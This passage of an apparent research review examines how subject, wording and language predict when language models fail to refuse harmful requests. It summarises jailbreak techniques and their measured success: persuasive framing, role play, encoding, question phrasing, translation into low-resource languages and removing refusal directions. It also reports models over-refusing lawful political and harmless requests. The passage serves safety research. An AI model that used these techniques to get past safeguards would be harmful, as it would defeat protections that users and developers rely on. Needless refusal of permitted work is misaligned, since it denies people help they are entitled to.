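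*The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) found a similar split in requests concerning domestic abuse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave justifications for the abuser without any warning in 11 replies. All 11 concerned tracking or monitoring a partner through technology, and none concerned harassment, coercion or the sharing of intimate images. The study attributes this to the model treating the technology as neutral and overlooking the abuse, though the pattern is based on only 11 replies.

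Broad subject labels hide such differences. In Van Doren and Ford's regression, too, the type of harm explained much less of the variation than differences between prompts with the same listed properties did.

### Political requests in Chinese and American models

Political requests allow a more controlled test of the policy explanation, because Chinese regulation restricts what models may produce on political subjects. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) compared four models developed in China with four developed in the United States. It used 58 political requests, on subjects such as election manipulation and press censorship, and 58 non-political harmful requests. The two sets were matched for severity overall, but individual requests were not paired.

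Liu and colleagues found that the gap between Chinese and American models' refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for the others. They compared the gaps because general caution among Chinese developers would raise refusals of both kinds. The difference could easily be chance, since about a quarter of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four produce one at least as large (p = 0.243). Without GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the estimate falls to −0.9 points. Four models per country are too few to support a general claim about Chinese and American models.

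A second experiment gave much clearer results by changing details within a request. Liu and colleagues wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set otherwise identical versions in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. The Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set abroad and 28.5% of those in fictional places. The adjusted gap between China and abroad was about 62 percentage points. American models also refused more often when the setting was China, rejecting 23% of those requests and 0% of those set abroad.

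The Chinese models also refused more requests for help with organising people (60%) than requests that only expressed an opinion (33%). The gap remained when the organisers supported the government. "Politics" is therefore too broad a subject to predict what these models will refuse, since the location and the activity both make a large difference. The requests were lawful, so these refusals aren't successes of safety training in the usual sense. They suggest that a developer's environment may shape what its models refuse, though the experiment cannot show whether regulation, training data or something else produced the pattern.

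Liu and colleagues also asked the Chinese models, in Chinese, to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them. Three of the four did so without refusing, and they correctly labelled 95% of the political criticism as involving no organising. Yet when asked in English to help with anti-government requests of this kind, the Chinese models refused 42% of them. So they don't seem to refuse because they mistake criticism for organising. The same method could show whether a model that answers a harmful request has recognised the harm.

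### Whether failures in different subjects move together

If one trait made a model safe on every subject, a developer could measure it on a few subjects and predict the model's safety on the rest. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for such a trait with the item response models described above. For the 134 of their 192 language models that had complete results, they estimated a separate ability on each of the eight benchmarks. They then used factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying traits that could explain why scores rise and fall together. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

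The three factors are:

- Refusal strictness, which links HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a benchmark of harmful requests in unusual literary styles. A test of over-refusal sits at the opposite end, so stricter models also tend to refuse more harmless requests.
- Truthfulness, which links TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, with Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests. It is almost unrelated to refusal strictness (correlation 0.01).
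- Contextual harm, which links AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, with a health benchmark. It has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

The factor names are the researchers' summaries of which benchmarks go together, and some groupings are odd. Do-Not-Answer, for example, is grouped with a truthfulness test for no obvious reason. The number of factors is also uncertain. One statistical criterion favours three and another favours two, and when Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed individual requests instead of benchmark scores, the third factor improved predictions for unseen models by less than half as much as the second. They regard the existence of at least two abilities as the firm result.

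None of the factors corresponds to a subject such as fraud or self-harm, because most of the benchmarks mix many subjects. In the study, models that are strict on one broad collection of harmful requests tend to be strict on another. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and shared requests can't account for much of this, since only 26 of SORRY-Bench's 440 requests duplicate any in the datasets SORRY-Bench drew on.

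Li and colleagues' results suggest that individual subjects are less predictable, because models with similar overall refusal rates can fail on different subjects. GPT-4o refused 79% of requests overall and Llama 3.1 70B refused 77%. But GPT-4o refused 20% of requests for specialised advice, while Llama refused 80%. On intellectual property, GPT-4o refused 90% and Llama refused 60%.

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found a single dominant factor on a multilingual safety benchmark. The two results are compatible. A benchmark that puts the same harmful requests in several languages scores the same behaviour each time, so results can vary mainly in general willingness to refuse. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' eight benchmarks cover a wider mix of behaviours and scoring methods, which tends to produce more factors.

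### Whether models represent refusal separately by subject

Researchers can also look inside a model to find out whether subjects share a common trait. As a model processes a request, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers subtract the average activations for harmless requests from the average for requests that the model should refuse, which gives them a refusal direction. Adding this direction to the activations makes the model refuse more, and removing it often makes the model comply.

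*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed 11 refusal directions, including one for each of SORRY-Bench's four domains, and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Among the four domains, the directions for hate speech and crime were the most similar, at 0.92. The direction for professional advice was the least similar to the other three, at 0.73 to 0.80. All four were much less similar (0.38 to 0.47) to the direction for incomplete requests, which a model declines because it lacks information.

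The directions differ more in geometry than in effect. Adding almost any of them made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly changed how the model worded its refusal. Joad and colleagues explain this by a core of internal features common to all kinds of refusal, with many specialised features around it. Tucker and Leon (2026), in *Domain-Specificity of Refusal Representations in Large Language Models*, go further and describe one universal direction whose removal weakens safeguards in every domain they compared. This may not hold for all models, because when Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction from Llama 3.1 8B, the model often still refused, which suggests that it has other routes to refusal.

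Some evidence suggests that different categories of refusal have separate mechanisms. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), removing the features tied to one category of refusal from the model Gemma 2 9B reduced refusals mainly in that category. But the study compared harmful content with questions about the model itself, which differ much more than fraud and violence do.

Models encode a request's subject, whether or not they use it to decide whether to refuse. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a simple classifier to identify ten categories of harm from the activations that also carry the refusal signal. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random request from a category above a random request from outside it, ranged from 0.89 for harassment to 0.97 for hate. The average AUC was already 0.90 at the first layer, so much of this information probably comes from the words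 of the request. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that refusal tracked harm in two of four models and broader moral content in a third, while the result for the fourth was unclear.

Evidence from model internals suggests that models refuse harmful requests on different subjects through a largely shared mechanism. Refusal training on one subject should therefore carry over to others to some extent. Among SORRY-Bench's domains, professional advice is the most likely exception.

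## Does the wording predict failure?

Changing only the wording of a harmful request can leave a model's failure rate almost unchanged or raise it by more than 60 percentage points. Wording means whatever can change while the information sought stays the same: grammatical form, register, vocabulary, dialect, spelling, and any reason or authority the user invokes. Persuasive framing and technical vocabulary raise the failure rate on nearly every model researchers have tried them on. Most other rewordings raise it on some models and lower it on others, partly because some models cannot read the reworded request.

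### SORRY-Bench's rewordings in 2024

Xie and colleagues reworded each of SORRY-Bench's 440 commands in 20 ways and tested eight models on the reworded commands. Five of the rewordings are translations, which the next section covers. The table gives the change in failure rate for the other 15.

| Rewording | Range across models (percentage points) | Models that failed more often |
|---|---|---|
| Question instead of command | −13 to +2 | 2 of 8 |
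| Slang | −11 to +12 | 4 of 8 |
| Uncommon dialect | −4 to +14 | 5 of 8 |
| Misspellings | −2 to +12 | 6 of 8 |
| Role play | −4 to +30 | 6 of 8 |
| Technical terms | +8 to +19 | 8 of 8 |
| Persuasive framing (five kinds) | 0 to +67 | 8 of 8 |
| Encoded text (four kinds) | −68 to +16 | 1 of 8 |

Persuasive framing had by far the largest effect. One kind raised Gemma 7B's failure rate from 18% to 85%. The competing objectives hypothesis predicts this, since persuasion gives the model a reason to help. But a persuasive rewording also adds content, such as a purpose, so it may no longer be quite the same request. The replies are also harder to judge. Xie and colleagues found that some contained a list that looked helpful but did nothing to meet the request.

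Technical terms had a smaller effect that varied much less across models. They raised the log-odds of failure by about 0.4 to 0.9 on every model, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5 to 2.5. Some of this effect may come from dual-use ambiguity, because technical language makes a request look like professional work.

Six of the eight models failed less often on questions, but the drop is convincing only for Vicuna (8 points), OpenChat (11) and Mistral (13). Each model answered each request once, and with 440 requests a difference of one or two points could easily be chance.

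### Requests that a model cannot read

Seven of the eight models failed on 5% or fewer of the encoded requests, including Mistral and OpenChat, which failed on about two thirds of the plain ones. Xie and colleagues attribute the low rates to the models being unable to decode the text. The models often replied with nonsense, which counts as a refusal. GPT-4o was better at decoding, and its failure rate rose from 30% to 42% and 46% on two of the encodings but fell to 10% and 0% on the other two.

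Capability is therefore a confounder of wording effects. A simple way to write this is

failure rate = *C* × (1 − *R*),

where *C* is the share of requests that the model understands well enough to answer and *R* is the share of those that it refuses. Suppose two models each refuse 40% of the encoded requests they understand. If one understands 5% of them and the other understands all of them, their failure rates are 3% and 60%, although their refusal training works equally well.

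A regression fitted mostly to weaker models would give encoding a large negative coefficient and predict that the next, more capable model will be safe on encoded requests. The coefficient could have the wrong sign for that model. The same problem probably affects heavy slang, unusual dialects and low-resource languages, though less severely. Researchers can check for it by estimating *C* from each model's replies to harmless requests worded in the same way, or by labelling incoherent replies separately from refusals.

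### Commands and questions in newer models

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Mood Matters* that phrasing a harmful request as a question raises the failure rate, the opposite of the SORRY-Bench result. They had a language model rewrite 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms, including a statement and four kinds of question. Sixteen open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, replied ten times to every version. A model counted as failing on a version if any of its ten replies gave harmful help.

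The same form had the highest failure rate on all 16 models. Compared with commands, it raised the failure rate by 15 points on Tulu 3 70B and by 71 points on Apertus 8B. Larger models did not reliably have a smaller gap, and in three of the eight model families the larger model's gap was wider.

Counting a request as a failure if any of ten replies fails inflates these gaps. On Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model that Klerings and colleagues studied separately, the widest gap was 60 points by this count and 24 points with a single reply. But even with single replies, Gemma failed on none of the commands and on 10% to 17% of the questions, so the counting method doesn't explain the conflict with SORRY-Bench. The models' failure rates on commands may explain more. Gemma refused every command, so rewording could only raise its failure rate, while the three models with a clear drop in SORRY-Bench were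 already failing on 35% to 68% of commands.

Klerings and colleagues attribute the effect to training data. In the training data for three open model families, 59% to 87% of user prompts ended in a command, depending on the training stage. To test this explanation, they fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on three different sets of safety examples.

| Form of the harmful request | Failure rate, no safety examples | Safety examples written as commands | Safety examples in mixed forms |
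|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Question (four kinds) | 69–86% | 38–58% | 10–13% |
| The worst form | 90% | 85% | 8% |

This is good evidence for mismatched generalisation. Refusals that the model learned from commands carried over well to statements, only partly to questions, and hardly at all to the worst form. But the safety examples can't be the whole cause, because the model trained without any also failed far more often on questions than on commands. The mixed examples also raised failures on commands from 0% to 23%. Klerings and colleagues suggest this happened because the model saw fewer refusals of commands, while the rest of its training still consisted mostly of commands to obey.

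The failures don't seem to come from an inability to recognise harm in an unfamiliar grammatical form. A simple classifier trained on the models' activations for commands told harmful requests from harmless ones about 70% of the time, and it did about as well on the other seven forms. That accuracy is only moderate, since guessing would be right half the time, but it hardly changed across forms, while the failure rate changed a great deal.

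### Persuasion in 2026

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested persuasion on three newer models that reason before they reply: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In every conversation, they asked for help making one of six regulated substances. For each of seven principles from the psychology of influence, they wrote a prompt that used the principle and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, 126,000 in all.

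Persuasion raised the failure rate from 35.3% to 51.3%, which nearly doubles the odds. The rate rose in all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19. This makes it the best-supported wording effect on recent models, but the study's design limits how far it generalises. Meincke and colleagues tested only six substances, and they chose ones that the models neither always refused nor always helped with. Persuasion has the most room to change the outcome on such requests, and it may do much less on requests that a model refuses almost every time.

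The increase ranged from 7 points for the weakest principles to 36 for the strongest, which depends on an earlier exchange in the conversation as well as on wording. The other six principles averaged about 12 points. Meincke and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the principles, because the effect varied substantially with the wording of each one.

Their control prompts support this warning. The controls for all seven principles used the same three models and the same six substances, without persuasion, yet their failure rates ranged from 19% to 57%. Incidental differences in setting and format therefore changed the failure rate by up to 38 points, more than twice the average effect of persuasion. A predictor that recorded only whether a request was persuasive would miss most of this variation.

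An earlier experiment by the same group, with 28,000 conversations on GPT-4o mini, found a rise from 33.4% to 72.1%. The two increases are not directly comparable, because the earlier experiment also included a much milder request, to insult the user. Newer models may resist persuasion better, but this comparison doesn't establish that.

### What false refusals can reveal

Some of the most detailed work on wording concerns over-refusal. *No for Some, Yes for Others*, whose regression appeared earlier, tested 16 open models on three harmless classification tasks. The prompts used nine phrasings and 15 personas, the kinds of people whose judgement the model had to imitate.

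The study also used a sensitivity measure based on the Wasserstein distance, which quantifies how far apart two probability distributions are. The measure compares the overall distribution of outcomes with the distribution once one factor is known. For a yes-or-no outcome such as refusal, it is the average gap between the overall refusal rate and the rate once the factor is known, rescaled to run from 0 (the factor makes no difference) to 1. If one model refuses 10% of prompts and another 30%, the overall rate is 20%, and knowing the model shifts it by 10 points on average.

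The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by task, persona and phrasing. When the task was to rate a text's offensiveness, refusal rates ranged from 0% for Qwen2.5 32B to 87% for Llama 2 13B. The average refusal rate across models was 14.7% for that task and 1.4% for a logic task. In the regression, switching from the logic task to the offensiveness task raised the log-odds of refusal by 4.16, while the persona coefficients ranged from −0.12 to 2.62.

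Phrasing's last-place ranking is misleading because it is based on an average over models that differ greatly. Qwen1.5 32B refused 17% of the offensiveness prompts overall, but 52% of those that left the answer format open. The study used three answer formats about equally often, so nearly all of this model's refusals came from the open format. Several other models almost never refused in any format, which brings the average effect of phrasing closer to zero.

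In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested whether the words that cause false refusals also affect refusals of harmful requests. They used eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. For each request, they found the word that pushed the model hardest towards refusal and replaced it with a synonym that sounded less harmful. This lowered refusals of harmless requests by 5 to 29 points and refusals of harmful ones by 8 to 23. Replacing an unimportant word in the harmless requests lowered refusals by only 1 to 5 points.

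Grammatical form shows a similar link. In Klerings and colleagues' tests, Gemma 2 2B refused 25% of harmless commands and 30% of harmless statements, compared with 8% to 17% of harmless requests in other forms. It also gave the least help with harmful requests when they were phrased as commands or statements. Within a single model, false refusals can therefore show which surface features its refusals depend on.

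They can't show how often the model will fail, because a model that stops refusing does not necessarily start helping. In the synonym test, refusals of harmful requests fell by up to 23 points, but an automated judge found that the share of harmful replies rose by no more than 4 points. False refusals also can't show which models are safer, because over-refusal and failure are almost uncorrelated, as described earlier.

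The same kind of wording may have opposite effects on harmless and harmful requests. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, stating a legal role multiplied false refusals by 2 to 20 in three of four small open models. The fourth, Qwen 3 8B, almost never refused. On real court judgments, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate also rose, from 19% to 40%. But when SORRY-Bench's rewordings cited an authority's approval, failures to refuse harmful requests rose by at least 20 points on all eight models. Both results can be right, since a user's own profession is different from someone else's endorsement and the studies tested different models. Still, using the false refusals to predict the effect of authority on SORRY-Bench would have given the wrong direction.

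*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compared prompts in standard English that stated the user's identity with prompts written in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Models refused the dialect prompts less often, and on political prompts the refusal rate fell from 8.2% to almost zero. We can't tell from refusal rates alone whether the dialect weakened the models' safeguards or the stated identity triggered refusals that the dialect prompts avoided.

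### Whether wording effects hold across models

The direction of the persuasion effect has held up best, staying the same across eight models from 2024 and three from 2026. The effect of technical terms was just as consistent in 2024, but the newer experiments described here did not test it again. The same grammatical form was worst on 16 models, although the size of the effect varied almost fivefold.

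Individual words are less consistent across models. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita ranked tens of thousands of words by how strongly each one pushed a model towards refusal. The correlations between models' rankings ran from 0.29 to 0.81, and only 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight models. They also tested six groups of words, 24 in total, that they expected to reassure the model, such as professional and educational terms, but no group reliably lowered refusals. They cite research on deliberate evasion which found that a change of style alone could raise failure rates on 25 frontier models by a factor of up to 18.

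Some social influence techniques even have opposite effects on different models. Jordan tested one that depends on the previous turn of the conversation. It raised compliance on four of nine production models, lowered it on three and had no clear effect on two. Without the technique, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied at similar rates, 29% and 25%. With it, Opus's rate rose to 66% and Gemini's fell to 2%. The requests were for critical opinions about institutions, so they were much less harmful than those in SORRY-Bench. When Jordan tried the technique on requests from public benchmarks that the models had refused, it did not significantly raise compliance on any model.

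Many rewordings make failure more likely on some models and less likely on others, so a regression that includes wording needs interactions between wording and model. Researchers can only estimate those interactions for models they have already tested. For a new model, the regression has to use average effects, in which these opposite effects partly cancel.

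## Does the language predict failure?

In 2023, a harmful request was substantially more likely to succeed in a low-resource language than in English. Lee and colleagues cite two studies from that year. In one, translating requests into such languages got past GPT-4's refusals. The other introduced MultiJail, a benchmark of 315 harmful requests, each in ten languages. Mismatched generalisation would explain the result, since refusal training was largely in English.

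The pattern is no longer consistent across models. Language now makes little difference to how most leading closed models, which are available only through the developer's service, respond to plain harmful requests. It still matters for some open models, and for closed models when they can fetch web pages. Some models even fail most often in English.

### Language and national setting in ROK-FORTRESS

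Translating a request about an American agency into Korean changes the language but leaves the setting American. Lee and colleagues varied language and setting separately in ROK-FORTRESS, a set of 1,235 requests about weapons, political violence, crime, and sensitive military or infrastructure information. Of these, 565 refer to no particular country and have an English and a Korean version. The other 670 have four versions, one for each combination of language and setting. Native Korean speakers translated the requests and replaced American institutions and places with Korean equivalents. The requests typically disguise their purpose, for example through role play.

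Each request comes with up to seven yes-or-no questions about harmful content that a reply might contain. A refusal scores 0, and any other reply scores

100 × Σ*wy* / Σ*w*,

where *w* is a question's weight, from 1 to 3 by severity, and *y* is 1 if the reply contains the content and 0 if it does not. If the questions have weights 1, 2 and 3 and the reply contains only the most severe item, it scores 50. The average score therefore measures how much harmful content a model provides, which is not the same as how often it fails.

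The average scores of the 14 models ranged from 6 to 51. On requests that refer to no particular country, all but two of the models, Qwen 3 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored lower in Korean than in English. The average drop across all 14 was 10 points, and Mistral Large 3 had the largest, at 28 points. The language effect appeared in all four subject areas. Moving the setting from the United States to Korea lowered scores less, by about 4 points on average.

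Switching the language to Korean lowered the scores of two Korean models, K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, but the drop was 7 to 8 points smaller when the setting was already Korean. The other two Korean models did not show this difference, so a model's country of origin does not predict it.

These results seem to contradict the 2023 finding, but the disguises may explain part of the difference. Red teamers had refined the requests by trying them on American models, and translation may have spoiled the wording that made them work. To test this, Lee and colleagues reduced every request to one or two plain sentences. On these, the models complied only 9.6% of the time on average, and the average gap between English and Korean shrank to 0.9 points.

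That average is small because language had opposite effects on different groups of models. The five closed models (Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, o4-mini and Gemini 3 Pro) complied 4.5 points less often in Korean. The five open models from outside Korea (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2, Llama 4, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen 3) complied 6.0 points more often in Korean. Among the Korean models, HyperCLOVA X and Kanana 2 were 15.0 and 7.1 points more cautious in Korean, and the other two hardly changed.

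For the open models, then, Korean weakened both the disguises and refusal training. The closed models seem to be more cautious simply because a request is in Korean. This caution isn't well targeted, because some models also refused up to about twice as many harmless requests in Korean. Nor does it fully explain why the disguises worked less well in Korean, because even when models answered the disguised requests, 12 of the 14 gave significantly less harmful content in Korean.

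Automated judges agreed with human labels less in Korean than in English, which could distort the comparison. However, in human labels for 97 of the requests, all five models covered scored lower in Korean, but the difference was significant for only two. For the direct requests, the judge counted even general or partial answers as compliance, so the compliance rates may overstate real failures.

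The effect of the Korean setting is less certain. Lee and colleagues cite two other benchmarks in which Korean cultural content raised failure rates. One used requests written by a language model, and the other added images and new questions about sensitive Korean topics. ROK-FORTRESS mostly swaps names and places while keeping the harmful aim the same, so it may miss harms specific to Korea.

### MultiJail on newer models

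Korean is not a low-resource language, so ROK-FORTRESS can't show whether the 2023 finding still holds. So Lee and colleagues also reran MultiJail on 13 models, most of them from 2025 or later. The failure rate averaged 24.5% in the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and 22.2% in the high-resource ones (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese). The 2.3-point difference could easily be chance (p = 0.24).

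| Model | Failure rate in low-resource languages minus high-resource ones (points) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.2, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.5 to 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4, Kimi K2, Qwen 3 | −1.5 to −0.1 |

Lee and colleagues write that the gaps for all frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within one point. Their figures support this for OpenAI and Anthropic but not for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The largest gaps were in two small open models and a large one, Mistral Large 3, so size alone does not explain them.

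The near-zero gaps may somewhat understate the effect of language, because MultiJail has been public since 2023 and developers may have trained newer models on its requests or similar ones. Four of the open models that complied more often in Korean on the new direct requests show no such weakness on MultiJail.

### Separating the language from the model and the request

A failure rate for each language can't show whether a failure comes from the model, the language, or the way one request comes across in that language. Zhang and colleagues separate these by extending the two-parameter item response model. The probability that model *j* responds safely to request *i* in language *k* is

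P(safe) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼₖ) − (βᵢ + γₖ + τᵢₖ)]).

- θⱼ is the model's general level of safety, and δⱼₖ is how much safer or less safe it is in language *k*.
- βᵢ is the request's difficulty in English.
- γₖ is the extra difficulty that language *k* adds to every request.
- τᵢₖ is the extra difficulty of this particular request in this particular language.
- αᵢ is the request's discrimination, as before.

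Suppose a request has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, and a model has a safety level of 1. In English, where δ, γ and τ are all zero, the model responds safely with probability σ(1), or 73%. If the model is 0.3 less safe in Swahili and Swahili adds 0.2 to the difficulty, the probability falls to σ(0.5), or 62%. If this request is also 2 points harder in Swahili than those general effects imply, the probability falls to σ(−1.5), or 18%.

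The data alone can't determine all these terms. Adding the same amount to γ and to every model's δ would leave every prediction unchanged, and so would raising γ while lowering every request's τ. Zhang and colleagues deal with the second problem by choosing 40 anchor requests that behaved similarly across languages and keeping their τ close to zero. They also assume that most other values of τ are small. In a realistic simulation where a quarter of the requests had real gaps, about 9% of the chosen anchors had such gaps, so the method works reasonably well.

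Zhang and colleagues fitted this model to 1.9 million replies, ten for each combination of 315 MultiJail requests, ten languages and 61 model configurations. The configurations are 16 models at up to four sampling settings each, so they provide less independent evidence than 61 different models would. Most are smaller, cheaper models, such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

#### Models that fail most in English

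English had the highest overall failure rate of the ten languages. This is due in large part to xAI's Grok models, which account for 16 of the 61 configurations and include the least safe ones. Grok models that do not reason before replying failed on 35.4% of requests in English and 18.8% in Bengali, while those that do reason failed on 10.0% and 6.8%.

Twenty-two configurations failed most often in English: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek, and two of the five from Claude. If each model is counted once, six of 16 did. GPT models more often had their highest failure rates in Swahili or Javanese, consistent with the 2023 finding.

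Poor comprehension is not the main reason Grok fails less often in languages other than English. An audit of its replies in English and the three low-resource languages found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of them. Correcting for these replies still left Grok's failure rate 6 to 9 points higher in English than in the low-resource languages.

The reversal also appeared in 22 of 53 configurations on XSafety, a second multilingual benchmark. However, eight GPT configurations showed it only on XSafety, and eight Grok configurations showed it only on the first benchmark. Failing most in English is therefore fairly common, but which models do so depends partly on the requests. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why this happens. One possibility is that these models are more cautious in other languages, as the closed models were in Korean.

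The estimated difficulty of the languages also only weakly supports the 2023 finding. Leaving aside differences between models, 44% of non-anchor requests were harder to refuse in Javanese than in English, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages, which include Bengali, another low-resource language. When a model answered the same request ten times, the results were more mixed in low-resource languages, so a test with one reply per request is less reliable in them.

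#### Gaps for particular requests

Much of the effect of language comes from τ, the gap for one request in one language. The median size of τ was 0.46, which changes the odds of failure by a factor of about 3.5 for a request with average discrimination.

Zhang and colleagues found that the largest gaps cluster in physical subjects such as theft and weapons, while abstract subjects such as discrimination have smaller gaps. They suggest that models may transfer physical concepts between languages less reliably. But the result for theft depends heavily on one request, about stealing a car, whose translations account for seven of the 15 largest gaps. Among the 100 largest gaps, those for theft averaged 4.02. Without these seven, the average would be about 2.1, slightly below the 2.17 for discrimination. The result for weapons is better evidence, with an average of 2.70 over 16 gaps. On XSafety,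 requests that try to override the model's instructions had the highest average gaps, not requests about theft or weapons.

The car request also shows how a mistranslation can create an apparent gap. Its Bengali version asks about warming up a car, so a helpful reply may not be a refusal failure. Native speakers of Bengali, Chinese and Thai rated 945 translations and found 40 of them poor or unintelligible. Six of those 40 were among the cases with the most extreme gaps, compared with about two expected by chance.

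Bad translations explain some outliers, but translation quality accounts for only about 1% of the variation in τ. Native speakers examined 30 large gaps where the translation was perfect. In 12 of them, they found a cultural mismatch, such as a reference to an American institution that means little in the other language.

Little else predicts τ. Language and type of harm together explain only 8.2% of its variation, partly because γ already accounts for each language's average effect. Knowing that a request is about theft and is in Thai therefore does little to predict whether that request is unusually risky in Thai.

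### African languages and unusable replies

Swahili is the only African language in MultiJail. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tested four small open models on 100 direct requests in English and Somali. The requests came from the English benchmarks HarmBench and AdvBench, and Dahir, a native Somali speaker, verified the translations. A model judge labelled each reply as a refusal, help or unclear (incoherent, off topic or in the wrong language).

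| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Helped in English | Helped in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 7% | 0% | 12% | 81% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 60% | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 25% | 4% | 4% | 71% |
| Aya 23 8B | 83% | 5% | 17% | 4% | 91% |

Three of the four models refused almost no harmful requests in Somali, but 273 of the 303 Somali replies that were not refusals were unclear. The average failure rate rose only from about 5% in English to 7.5% in Somali, and Aya's fell. Dahir read the 30 replies labelled as help and found only nine coherent passages of Somali, all from Gemma. Some of the others were mostly computer code, which could be usable regardless of the language around it.

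As with the encoded requests, a low failure rate in Somali may only reflect a lack of ability. In a control test with 50 harmless Somali requests, Gemma gave a helpful reply to 32% and the other models to 2% or fewer, so Gemma's results are more informative. Excluding unclear replies, Gemma refused 86% of the harmful requests in Somali and 100% in English, so its refusal training seems somewhat less effective in Somali. Dahir both translated the requests and checked the judge's labels, so an independent check would make these figures more reliable.

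*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) covers ten African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu. The requests are set in countries where people speak these languages, and the English versions keep the same setting, so the comparison doesn't mix the effect of language with that of culture. About half of the requests are harmless. A model judge gave each reply separate scores out of 100 for how well it handled safety and for the quality of its language. The table shows six of the ten models.

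| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

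The two closed models' safety scores fell by only 2 and 5 points in African languages, while the open models' scores fell by about 19 to 44. The score also covers harmless requests and penalises replies that are unsafe in form without being useful, so it is not a failure rate. Azime and colleagues often found what they call incidental non-assistance, in which a model gives no harmful help only because its reply is garbled or incomplete.

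A model may be able to identify harmful requests in a language and still lack a reliable way of declining them. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a model adapted for African languages, sorted requests into harmful and harmless ones with an average F1 score of 90.6% in African languages. F1 combines missed harms and false alarms. But the model's own replies scored only 55.1 for safety.

The evidence that refusals collapse in West African languages is weaker. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. With only 14 requests per language, a rate of 35% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 65%.

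The comparison also has two more serious flaws. The English requests were blunt, while those in African languages used cultural framings such as folklore or historical research, so the difference in wording may explain the gap. The test detected refusals mainly by looking for English phrases, and would count a refusal in Yoruba as help unless it was very short. Faruna describes four cases where the help was real and harmful, one in each African language, but we can't tell from the refusal rates how common such cases were.

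### Request language and answer language

Models usually answer Hindi requests in Hindi, so if they fail more often in Hindi, the cause could be the language they read or the language they write. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, separated the two effects in ten models that could fetch web pages.

Each of the 296 harmful requests came with the address of a page that directly helped with the task. The model first decided whether to fetch the page and then wrote an answer. In the main comparison, the request stayed in English and the page was in Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili. Nawal and colleagues told the model to answer either in English or in the language of the page.

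Four closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1) gave harmful answers 50.3% of the time when told to answer in English and 57.4% of the time when told to answer in the page's language. These rates count only cases in which the model fetched the page under both instructions, so they are much higher than the rates for all requests would be. Of the answers that became harmful, 52% had been refusals in English.

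The increase was 12.3 points for Chinese and Hindi. For Igbo and Swahili it was 1.4 points, which could be chance. GPT-4.1's rate fell by 21.7 points in Swahili, which offset increases in the other three models. Translating the page while leaving the answer language open produced no consistent increase, and most answers stayed in English. Having a model write in another language can therefore weaken its refusals here, even though reading foreign text is not enough to do so.

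This effect does not seem to come from the judge treating languages differently. The rise was 5.4 points with a second judge, and 6.0 points when the first judge scored English translations of the answers. However, the instruction about the answer language came before the model decided whether to fetch the page, so it may have influenced which cases entered the comparison.

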